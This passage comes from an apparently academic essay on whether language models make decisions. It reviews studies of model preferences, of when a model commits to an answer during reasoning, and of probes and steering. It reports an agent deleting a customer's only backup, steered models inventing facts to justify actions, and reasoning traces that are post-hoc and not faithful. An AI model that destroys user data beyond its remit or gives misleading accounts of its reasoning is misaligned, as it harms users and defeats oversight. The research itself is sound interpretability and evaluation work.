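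The results on risk are harder to interpret. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes of each colour there are, guesses the colour of the box hiding the coin, and bets between 5 and 95 per cent of the current score. The models nearly always picked the more common colour. People bet around 25 per cent when the split was six to four, and much more when it was nine to one. The models adjusted their bets less. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent whatever the odds, and GPT-4o generally bet less than 50 per cent. Gemini bet the least, though it bet noticeably more when the odds were good.

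Li and colleagues treat this as a lack of risk adjustment, but whether it is a mistake depends on the standard used. If a player wins with probability p, betting a fraction b of the score changes it on average by a fraction b(2p − 1). To maximise the average score, the player should therefore bet the full 95 per cent whenever p is above one half, as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 nearly did. To make the score grow as fast as possible over many rounds, the player should bet a fraction 2p − 1, which is 20 per cent when p is 0.6 and 80 per cent when p is 0.9. People's bets are closer to this second pattern. GPT-4o's moderate, nearly constant bets fit neither standard, so they are better evidence of a failure to weigh the stakes.

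### Whether the choices fit one ranking

A system that ranks its options by a norm should make choices that fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and made them answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a model in which the probability of choosing x over y is

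P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, which measures how much the model favours it, and σ² is the variance of that utility from one answer to the next. Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time.

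The clearest sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. GPT-4o's ranking also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them, added typing errors or relabelled the options. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

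*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers depended on how the questions were posed. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another test, models compared versions of job applicants' cover letters, and their preferences shifted when the researchers asked for reasons first or changed the model's role from hiring manager to career coach.

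These two papers mostly measure different things, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. Mazeika and colleagues force a choice between two outcomes and check whether many such choices fit one ranking. Khan and colleagues change how they ask a question and check whether the answer stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders of the two outcomes, which removes one kind of sensitivity to presentation before they measure coherence.

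Two studies disagree about whether GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their country. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from its choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives in the same 11 countries and found a similar kind of hierarchy when it had to favour one side. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it for every pair, which suggests that the forced format created the preference. But Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked outright, so GPT-4o could have learned to give neutral answers on sensitive subjects. In both experiments GPT-4o only answered questions, so neither shows what it would do if it had, for example, medical aid to distribute.

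### Position effects and mixed rankings

Models sometimes pick the option in the same position, first or second, even when the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that position matters most when two options have nearly equal utility.

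But a constant bias towards one position would produce the same pattern. Suppose the probability of choosing the first option is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is how much better that option is, and its position adds 0.5 to d. Between equal options, this raises the probability from 50 to 62 per cent. When the first option is better by 4, the probability rises only from 98.2 to 98.9 per cent. The results show that differences in value can outweigh position, but not that a model uses position to signal indifference. The distinction may matter little for the disk agent, because if deleting and asking were nearly equal in value, the order in which its instructions listed them could determine what happened to the backup.

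*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares models' choices on subjects such as populations, jokes and whom to sacrifice in moral dilemmas, while controlling for order, wording and labels. Several hidden rankings predict these choices better than a single ranking does. A mixture of rankings can be incoherent even if each one is coherent. For example, a system that uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often will prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each two-thirds of the time.

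A coherent ranking is evidence that some standard guides a language model's choices, but that standard may belong to a role the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians and obtained a ranking for each. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. So a prompt can change which ranking a model's choices follow.

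### Choosing work and working for a reward

Most of these experiments record only what a model answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start work on whatever they chose, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent. In one experiment, the models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. They were usually more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required equally long output. This difference was larger in more capable models.

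In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Based on the fitted scores, they would choose such a question only about 14 per cent of the time over an otherwise identical one. More capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67, or −0.60 without models that strongly preferred one position). For choices between work tasks from different industries, leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues (2026), which found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

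Wang and colleagues argue that these choices have real consequences for the models, because each model has to do the work it picks. This design works with people because they find some work unpleasant. We don't know whether a model has anything to gain or lose by converting 160 temperatures, so we can conclude only that its choice predicts what it does next. That is still better evidence than an answer about a hypothetical parrot, and it is enough to say that the model behaves as if it chooses.

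Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, by the same forced-choice method as Mazeika and colleagues. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund either something the model ranked highly or something it ranked low. Other language models judged the work without seeing this promise.

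Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no prize. The models could do better, because work done with an added plea for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also responded to some consequences, as their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause when winning would fund something harmful.

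Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by forced choice don't act as incentives. That fits their results, but the models may still have evaluated the outcomes. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the task, so a model might work equally well for outcomes it ranks differently, as a conscientious translator does for a charity she loves and one she finds dull. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed effects or none on their performance. Preferences seem to predict what a model recommends or refuses better than how hard it works. For the disk agent, a questionnaire ranking would be weak evidence about what it will do with a delete command.

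### Results on the tests for plants and bacteria

Language models pass the tests that vary information. In the Wisconsin and Iowa tasks, feedback changed what they chose. This result is easier to get with language models than with dodder. Runyon and colleagues had to use scented rubber to separate the information about a tomato plant from the plant itself, but a language model receives only text about its options, so nearly every experiment on one already makes that separation. Li and colleagues' models also depended on a list of past rounds in the prompt. An experimenter could delete that list and leave no trace of the earlier rounds, so these models don't meet Severs and Wang's requirement that past interactions leave a record nobody can erase.

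The results are mixed when experimenters vary the options or their positions. GPT-OSS-20B did equally well when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected the maze or swapped the start with the goal. But the useless key, a dummy option like the artificial plant in the dodder experiment, attracted the model more than it should have. In direct choices between two options, several of Wang and colleagues' 20 models had large position biases. Khan and colleagues' models failed a test that has no close equivalent for plants, giving different answers when only the format of the question changed.

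Varying the stakes also gives mixed results. GPT-4o switched from the car to the money as the sum rose, a trade-off like the slime mould's between food and danger, though only in answers to hypothetical questions. Its bets in the Cambridge task were nearly constant, which counts against the view that it behaves as if it chooses. Zhou and Ackerman's prizes changed the quality of models' work only when the prizes were harmful.

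None of these experiments varied a model's internal state the way Ladd and Simpson varied flies' hunger. It isn't obvious what would correspond to hunger in a model, but one candidate is the agent's remaining budget of steps or money. Varying that budget would allow a version of the pea experiment, in which the agent should gamble only when the safe option wouldn't leave it enough to finish its task. The evaluator would have to disguise the problem, because models have probably read about it.

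There are also few results on long tasks. GPT-OSS-20B took many steps but was far from the most capable model of 2026. Wang and colleagues tested stronger models, but they cut off the work tasks after 300 tokens and limited free-activity sessions to ten turns. None of these experiments gave an agent a harmful shortcut during a long job and then varied how much harm the shortcut would do. Until someone runs that test, findings that language models respond to consequences in card games and mazes are only indirect evidence about an agent that deletes a backup.

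## When a language model settles on an action

Suppose the disk agent writes 300 words about whether to delete the backup or ask the user, and then deletes it. It may have settled on deletion before the first word, halfway through or in the last sentence. Behavioural tests can't distinguish these cases because they record only the agent's final action. On Mele's strict account, a decision is a moment when an open question becomes settled, so applying that account to a language model requires knowing whether there is such a moment. In 2026 several research groups looked for the point of commitment, after which the favoured option no longer changes before the action.

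### A definition that can be computed

The most exact definition is the one that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give for questions with two possible answers. At any point in its output, a model assigns some probability to every continuation, including those that would state the answer immediately. A researcher can therefore stop at that point and compute S(yes), the log-probability of continuing with "yes", and S(no), the same for "no". The difference is

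δ = S(yes) − S(no).

If the continuation that states "yes" has a probability of 0.012 and the one that states "no" has 0.001, then δ is ln 12, or about 2.5, even though the model is unlikely to write either next. If we count only these two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−δ)), which is 92 per cent.

The model has committed at the earliest point where δ favours its eventual answer, the size of δ is at least 2 (88 per cent), and the favoured answer doesn't change again before the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the point where the answer becomes readable in the text. Restarting the model halfway and checking whether it gives the same answer would be a poor substitute. In the main experiments the program always picked the most probable token, so a restarted model would have written the same text again.

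Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, whether the total was even or odd, and a verdict. The verdict appeared after 43 tokens on average, and the model had committed to it about 17 tokens earlier. When asked whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another, the model committed 31 tokens before the verdict, which appeared after about 37 tokens.

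The shorter lead is not very surprising, because the fourth line of the template shows whether the total is even, so a person could also predict the verdict a few tokens early. The comparison task is more interesting because the model committed after only five or six tokens on average, presumably before it had finished the first sum. It answered 84 per cent of these questions correctly but also committed to wrong answers, so δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

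Steering had little effect on these answers. At the strongest setting, it moved δ in the intended direction at 68 per cent of points, but by an average of only 0.115, compared with an average size of 2.58 before steering. A shift of 0.115 lowers a probability of 93 per cent to 92 per cent. In a small follow-up test, no final answer changed.

Unlike the threshold in a fly's cells, this one triggers nothing, and the model carries on filling in its template when δ reaches 2. The researchers chose that number, but the finding doesn't depend on it, because the lead remained positive when they raised the threshold to 8. Whether the model has committed at a given point also depends on what it does later, so nobody can be certain until the run is over.

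### Tool calls before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model given a request and a list of tools calls one. This choice is closer to deleting a backup than a yes-or-no answer about arithmetic is. They trained probes on the internal activity of two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before each model wrote the first token of its reasoning. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it didn't, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 90 per cent of the time on each of two benchmarks. The probes did worse early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The choice the probes detected at the start matched the one at the end in over 80 per cent of cases.

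Such a probe could be detecting whether a suitable tool is available, rather than a choice. Some requests came with no tools, and others came with tools that didn't suit the request. If the model had represented only the lack of a suitable tool, the probe would already have most of the information required for its prediction, before the model had chosen anything.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried steering. They subtracted the model's average activity before no call from its average activity before a call, then pushed the model along the resulting direction. According to the abstract, this flipped the action in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. At the strongest setting, GLM had both the lowest and the highest rates. On one benchmark it dropped only 11 per cent of its tool calls, while on the other it made a call in 79 per cent of the cases where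 it would otherwise have made none. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no actions, which is a good control because it rules out that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

The reasoning often justified the new action. One user typed "play baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, Qwen noted the same problem in its reasoning but then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such traces. On one benchmark, they gave the same classification to 58 tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen, and in 53 of them Qwen had invented facts or intentions in its reasoning to support the call. Of the 27 suppressed calls that both judges classified alike, 18 instead came with longer and more hesitant reasoning.

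The steering experiment doesn't quite establish the order that the paper's title suggests, in which the model decides first and thinks afterwards. The direction came from activity before the reasoning, but Esakkiraja and colleagues applied it while the model processed the prompt and again at every token it wrote. The lamp in the fly experiment, by contrast, flashed only once, at the start of a choice. Steering may have worked by changing the reasoning as the model produced it, or by acting on the final choice, and in either case the early state could have been irrelevant. Qwen was easier to steer when it reasoned than when it didn't (62 against 29 per cent for induced calls on one benchmark), which would fit this explanation.

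Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found something similar for yes-or-no questions in five small models. Before the models began reasoning, probes predicted their eventual answers almost perfectly on tasks that involved spotting anachronisms or judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the models most, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering the models along the probe's direction flipped many answers, and in one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player to support the answer it had been steered towards. Random directions also flipped many answers, levelling off at around half, as guessing between two options would, but the probe's direction flipped more. Like Esakkiraja and colleagues, though, they steered at every token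 of the reasoning.

Other tests by Cox and colleagues suggest that an early answer is more like a first inclination than a commitment. When they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers. But when they put a mistake into the reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though reasoning had helped least on that task.

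### Settling halfway through

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B as a multi-step agent in text mazes with a key and a locked door, like those Arghal and colleagues had used. The agent wrote a reasoning trace before each move. The researchers cut the trace off at many points, made the model choose immediately between the four possible moves, and recorded the probability of each. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the most probable move stayed the same.

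Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49 per cent of the way through the trace, and the favoured move changed six times on average before the agent committed. The probability of the move that the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost identical in the text before any move was named, so it wasn't simply a result of the trace already containing the answer. In 753 decisions the trace also contained an explicit statement of the choice. In nearly all of these, the preference had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

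Some of the six changes of mind may be trivial rather than signs of weighing options. Okcu and colleagues, unlike Zhang and colleagues, required no minimum margin to count a change. If two moves lead to the goal equally fast, the favourite can switch back and forth on a difference of one percentage point.

The same model settles at a similar stage on quite different problems. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's commitment point as the sentence in its reasoning that raises its confidence most. In mathematics, logic and science questions, GPT-OSS-20B reached this point 43 to 68 per cent of the way through its reasoning, whereas a Gemma model from Google often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent. Every trace has such a sentence, so finding one isn't evidence of a sudden transition. But the largest rise in GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics traces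 was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which does look like a sudden transition. Okcu and colleagues describe a gradual one. Part of the difference may come from averaging, because many sudden transitions at different points average out to a smooth curve. Averaging can't explain all of it, given the repeated switches within single decisions.

To check that the text after the commitment point mattered less, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in traces from a mathematics competition. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers up to that point and cut the trace off there, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs. When they altered the same share of numbers after that point and used the full trace, the model kept its answer in 95 per cent of runs. The later text often contained hedges and rechecks that would have looked like real deliberation to a reader. Scalena and colleagues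 caution that it may still serve a purpose other than determining the answer, such as supporting a later turn of the conversation.

Okcu and colleagues instead combined the prompt for one maze position with part of the reasoning the agent had written for another, where it had made a different move. The model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning. The move that belonged to that reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the agent had originally made in the position in the prompt. The researchers also tried adding a single sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct. The model always switched if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even at 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the most probable move only 9.6 per cent of the time.

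So a model can be talked out of a move it has nearly settled on. It may still have decided on that move, since people also abandon intentions when someone gives them a reason. But "commitment" in these studies means only that the favoured option didn't change during the actual run. It might well have changed if the text had been slightly different.

Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues steered the model over a window of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could read quite well how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as random steering. Replacing the whole internal state of those tokens with the state from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. A likely reason is that the model computes its next token from all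 the preceding text, including hundreds of earlier tokens that supported the original move and were not edited.

### The belief–action gap

An agent can make a bad move because it is wrong about where it is, because it values the wrong thing, or because it fails to act on those beliefs and values. Okcu and colleagues tried to isolate the third cause. They used probes to estimate where the agent "believes" it is, meaning only what its internal activity encodes about its position, and inferred from its past moves how much it values each position.

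Suppose the probes assign an 80 per cent probability to the agent being in a cell where stepping left reaches a position worth 1 and stepping right reaches one worth 0. They assign the other 20 per cent to a cell where these values are reversed. Stepping left is then worth 0.8 on average and stepping right 0.2. If the agent steps right, its belief–action gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the value it loses by not taking the best move given its own beliefs. An agent that knew exactly where it was could always get 1, so the remaining 0.2 of lost value is due to uncertainty. If the agent steps left, its gap is zero, even if it is actually in the other cell and should have stepped right.

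Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it reasoned. The probes' estimate of its position became less precise as it reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a more precise representation of the maze.

The finding depends heavily on the inferred values, which predict the agent's moves poorly. In new cases, they predicted the move correctly 29 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The gap before reasoning could be large because the inferred values are wrong, so its drop may partly reflect a better model of the agent rather than a better-organised agent. In three cases that do not depend on the inferred values, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked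 the way and then walked into it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Han, Kim and Jeon's *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a problem for every study that relies on probes. Suppose the disk agent is about to write in its trace that one option would be to delete the backup. Its internal activity must encode the word "delete" at that moment for the agent to write it. A probe may detect this and classify it as a decision to delete, although the agent rejects the idea in the next sentence.

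They tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. They chose points where the model's reasoning was about to mention a wrong candidate for the first time and had not yet named the right one. At each point, they trained one probe to read the next name and another to read the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6 per cent of the time and the probe for the final answer 22.1 per cent, barely above the 18.6 per cent expected from guessing. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. A probe's accuracy rose from 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer to 86 per cent one token before.

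The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The probes read the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. The model, task, type of probe and positions had all changed together, so nobody knows which change caused the reversal. Han and colleagues' tests for a causal effect failed the checks they had set in advance, and they draw no conclusion from those tests.

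Because of this problem, a high score from a probe in the middle of a trace is weak evidence of a decision unless the researchers have ruled out that the probe is picking up the next word. The problem doesn't invalidate the other results. Esakkiraja and colleagues usually read their probe hundreds of tokens before the tool call, so it wasn't picking up the next word. Okcu and colleagues forced a choice instead of training a probe, and checked the text before the first mention of a move.

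Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task takes no planning. The paper instead proposes a causal test. If a model is planning to write a word, its representation of that word should cause the model to write the words that lead up to it. A model may well represent "Austin" early in a sentence about the capital of Texas, but that representation is probably not why the model writes "is" just before "Austin".

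Addition is a clear example of information that is present in a model but hard to control. Adding 47 and 38 gives 85, but a model that lost the carried 1 would give 75. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could read carries from versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then swapped internal activity between pairs of problems with opposite carries, which should have changed one digit of the answer in a predictable way. In 64 test problems, direct replacement never produced the whole predicted answer. A method that learned which part of the activity to swap produced it in 1.6 per cent of cases for one version and 12.5 per cent for another. These failures don't prove that the readable information is unused, because the model might compute carries in a way that these methods don't capture.

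### Why some studies find early commitment and others late

How early a model's final answer can be read depends a good deal on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B: probes, forced answers and a second language model that read only the reasoning. On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the final answer was often readable from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident from beginning to end. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term "New World Order" and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed steady. On harder graduate-level science questions, probes and forced answers were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved almost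 in step with what the second model could infer from the text.

Some problems can't be settled early because every step can change the answer. For example, when a model works out whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list, the last item can reverse the result. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes on Qwen3-32B predicted the answers to such problems no better than chance until the model reached the final step of its count, when their accuracy rose above 90 per cent. Cox and colleagues' weak results for logical deduction fit the same pattern.

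The contrast also appears between two kinds of action. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide when to speak. In a version trained to choose without reasoning, probes could detect the choice as soon as the model had read the conversation. When the model reasoned first, the choice became detectable only during the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues found the choice to call a tool much earlier, perhaps because whether a request matches a tool is fairly obvious from the request, while noticing that a group has accepted a wrong deadline takes some working out.

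Reasoning also changed what Qwen3-8B did. It cut the untrained model's interruptions from 99 to 23 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, but also made it miss far more of the moments when it should have spoken. Here it would be misleading to say that the model had already chosen and merely explained itself afterwards. Mendi and Bent also warn about probes for rare actions. Only about 13 per cent of moments called for speaking, so if the model chose correctly, a probe that always predicted silence would be right about 87 per cent of the time.

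Researchers also select different cases. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which are the ones where Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers. And they define commitment differently, which can matter more than anything in the model. Take a made-up trace in which the disk agent chooses between deleting and asking, with the probability of deleting measured at ten evenly spaced points:

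0.45, 0.55, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95.

The largest rise in confidence comes at the third point, so Scalena and colleagues' rule puts commitment there. The agent still favours asking at the fifth point, so on Okcu and colleagues' rule it commits at the sixth. Zhang and colleagues' rule requires at least 88 per cent, which the agent reaches at the ninth. One trace therefore gives commitment at 30, 60 or 90 per cent. (In the traces that Scalena and colleagues kept, confidence stayed high after the jump, so their rule would rarely have misled them in this way.)

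Dalton uses a fourth rule, under which a model commits only when its forced answer is correct and stays correct. Halfway through the reasoning on addition problems, at most 18.8 per cent of runs met this rule, whichever version of the model wrote the reasoning and whichever version answered. The models could often answer correctly before any reasoning, then answered wrongly when the text was full of partial sums, and answered correctly again near the end. Dalton therefore argues that a model has not committed to an answer just because the answer can be read out early. The point is sound, but the rule makes commitment look later or rarer than the other rules do, because it never counts a model that settles firmly on a wrong sum as committed.

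When researchers force an answer by adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", they push the model to settle a question that it might have left open. The result shows what the model would answer if interrupted, and a person's answer when interrupted mid-calculation is often a poor guide to what they think. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an internal measure of commitment with the appearance of the answer in the text, across nine models and seven benchmarks. The two aligned on only 61.9 per cent of steps on average.

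### How this compares with the fly

The fly researchers found cells that accumulate evidence and changed the fly's choices by disturbing those cells. The language model studies have done parts of this, but none has done all of it.

Nobody has located the process that makes the choice. Zhang and colleagues ranked the model's attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, by how well each one predicted δ. Steering through the best predictors moved δ by 0.026 on average, while steering through randomly chosen heads moved it by 0.070, so the heads that best predicted the preference were not the most effective places to change it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many heads. A process spread out this way could still count as a decision, since no single bee chooses a swarm's home either, but researchers have no specific part to test.

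The evidence that intervening changes the choice is better. For tool calls, a push in one direction often changed the action. A push in an unrelated direction never did, and this served as a control, like the flies that had the light-sensitive channel in the wrong type of cell. The main weakness is that the push never stopped. Zhang and colleagues and Okcu and colleagues tried briefer or more local edits, which had little effect, though they used different tasks and models. A fairer comparison would be to steer a model only before its reasoning begins and see whether it still makes the tool call.

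There is little sign so far of evidence accumulation. On mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's traces averaged 688 tokens when it first leaned confidently towards a different answer, and 306 when it went straight to its final one. But as with the flies, slowness alone doesn't prove accumulation, and the sudden jumps that Scalena and colleagues found look more like the model finding a missing piece than evidence gradually building towards a bound.

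The reasoning trace comes closer to meeting the fly standard than any other part of the agent. It is easy to locate, and changing it changes what the agent does. Adding a sentence that recommends a move is a weak test, because it gives the model new evidence, as a stronger odour would give a fly. The transplants are a better test because they replaced the agent's reasoning without changing the maze, and the agent's choice usually followed the new reasoning. For this task, at least, it would be wrong to call the trace an explanation produced after the decision, even if its second half has little effect on the choice.

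Researchers can use these measurements to narrow down where to look for evaluation of options, because any process that weighs deleting against asking must happen before the commitment point. None of the measurements establishes that the model evaluated its options, since a coin toss also reaches a fixed outcome without weighing anything.

### Larger models and longer jobs

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, because probes and steering require access to a model's internal activity. The main exceptions, both from 2025, are DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. Outside researchers can't run the same tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. Boppana and colleagues found that they could generally read MMLU answers earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family. If that trend continues, a frontier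 model may settle sooner than a small one on the same problem because the problem is easier for it.

The evidence on frontier models is thinner. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a Claude model planned a rhyme before writing the line of poetry. In *The illusion of reasoning*, Basu and Chakraborty tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus, by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. They describe some of the reasoning as decorative. Their method needs no access to a model's internals, but it can miss sentences that matter. If a model states twice in its reasoning that a folder holds the only copy of a customer's data, removing either sentence may not change what the model does with the folder, but removing both might.

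Scalena and colleagues point out that their notion of a single final answer may not carry over to agents that use tools over many steps. The disk agent lists directories, opens files and checks sizes before it deletes anything, and each of those actions has its own commitment point. The agent might settle on deleting the backup ten steps earlier, while reading a file list. It might also never settle on deleting the backup in particular, but only on deleting whatever came first in a list sorted by size.

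## Objections to saying that a language model decides

Some critics think a language model can't decide anything, because of the kind of thing it is, however it behaves and whatever a probe finds inside it. Even a complete record of when the disk agent settled on deletion wouldn't persuade them that it made a decision. The most familiar argument for this view starts from how a model picks its next token.

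### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that drawing an output at random from a learned distribution is not choice. As an argument about decisions, the objection runs like this:

1. A language model produces its output by computing a probability for each possible next token and sampling from the result.
2. Sampling from a learned distribution involves no evaluation of alternatives.
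3. A decision requires an evaluation of alternatives.
4. So a language model's outputs are not decisions.

The first premise is true, and the third is close to the working definition, so the argument depends on the second. Keshet supports it by noting, correctly, that randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. If the disk agent deletes the backup in 73 runs out of 100 and asks the user in the other 27, the variation is not evidence of choice, because a loaded coin would vary in the same way.

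We can test the premise by turning off the randomness. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. If deleting scores 2 and asking scores 1, the agent deletes every time. If a line saying the customer has no other copy changes those scores to 1 and 2, the agent asks every time. Neither run involves chance, yet the outcome still depends on information about the options, so the computation that produces the scores must be what selects between them. With sampling at temperature 1, the same line cuts the probability of deletion from 73 to 27 per cent. Chance makes the selection less reliable but doesn't replace it. By contrast, a bacterium that stops growing at random is equally likely to stop whatever conditions are coming.

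Keshet counts greedy decoding as another sampling strategy and wouldn't accept that it makes a model a chooser. That is consistent, but it means the objection doesn't depend on sampling. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) denies that AI systems have agency, partly because they behave deterministically, and attributes any randomness to settings that developers chose. If fixed and random outcomes both rule out a decision, then no physical mechanism, including a fly's neurons, could decide anything.

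Calling a model's output "only a probability distribution" describes what a process tends to do, which doesn't rule out a decision. The drift-diffusion model also yields only probabilities, such as a 73 per cent chance of a correct turn, and biologists use it to explain how flies decide. To rule out a decision, a critic would have to show that nothing in the computation behind the distribution compares the options. Keshet argues that because the training objective captures statistical regularities and not truth, the model's competence must come from pattern recognition without any grasp of meaning. This infers what a model does from what it was trained to do, an inference of the kind Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained to predict text could well form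 something like beliefs, since representing the world accurately helps it predict.

Keshet's description of training is also incomplete because it limits sampling to when models are in use. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a training stage for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 in which the model generates several chains of reasoning and receives more reward for the better ones. This stage adjusts the model according to how good its own outputs are, not just how closely they resemble existing text.

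None of this proves that a particular model compares deleting with asking. The steering and transplant experiments found only that changing a model's internal activity or its reasoning trace can change what it does. It would take further experiments to settle whether a model makes that comparison, so the sampling objection cannot rule it out without them.

### Commitments and borrowed meaning

Keshet concludes that language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility, because responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Someone who deceives a friend expresses a commitment, however bad, and the friend can demand a justification, whereas someone who knocks a friend over during an epileptic seizure expresses none. To bear commitments, an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet holds that language models never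 meet either requirement.

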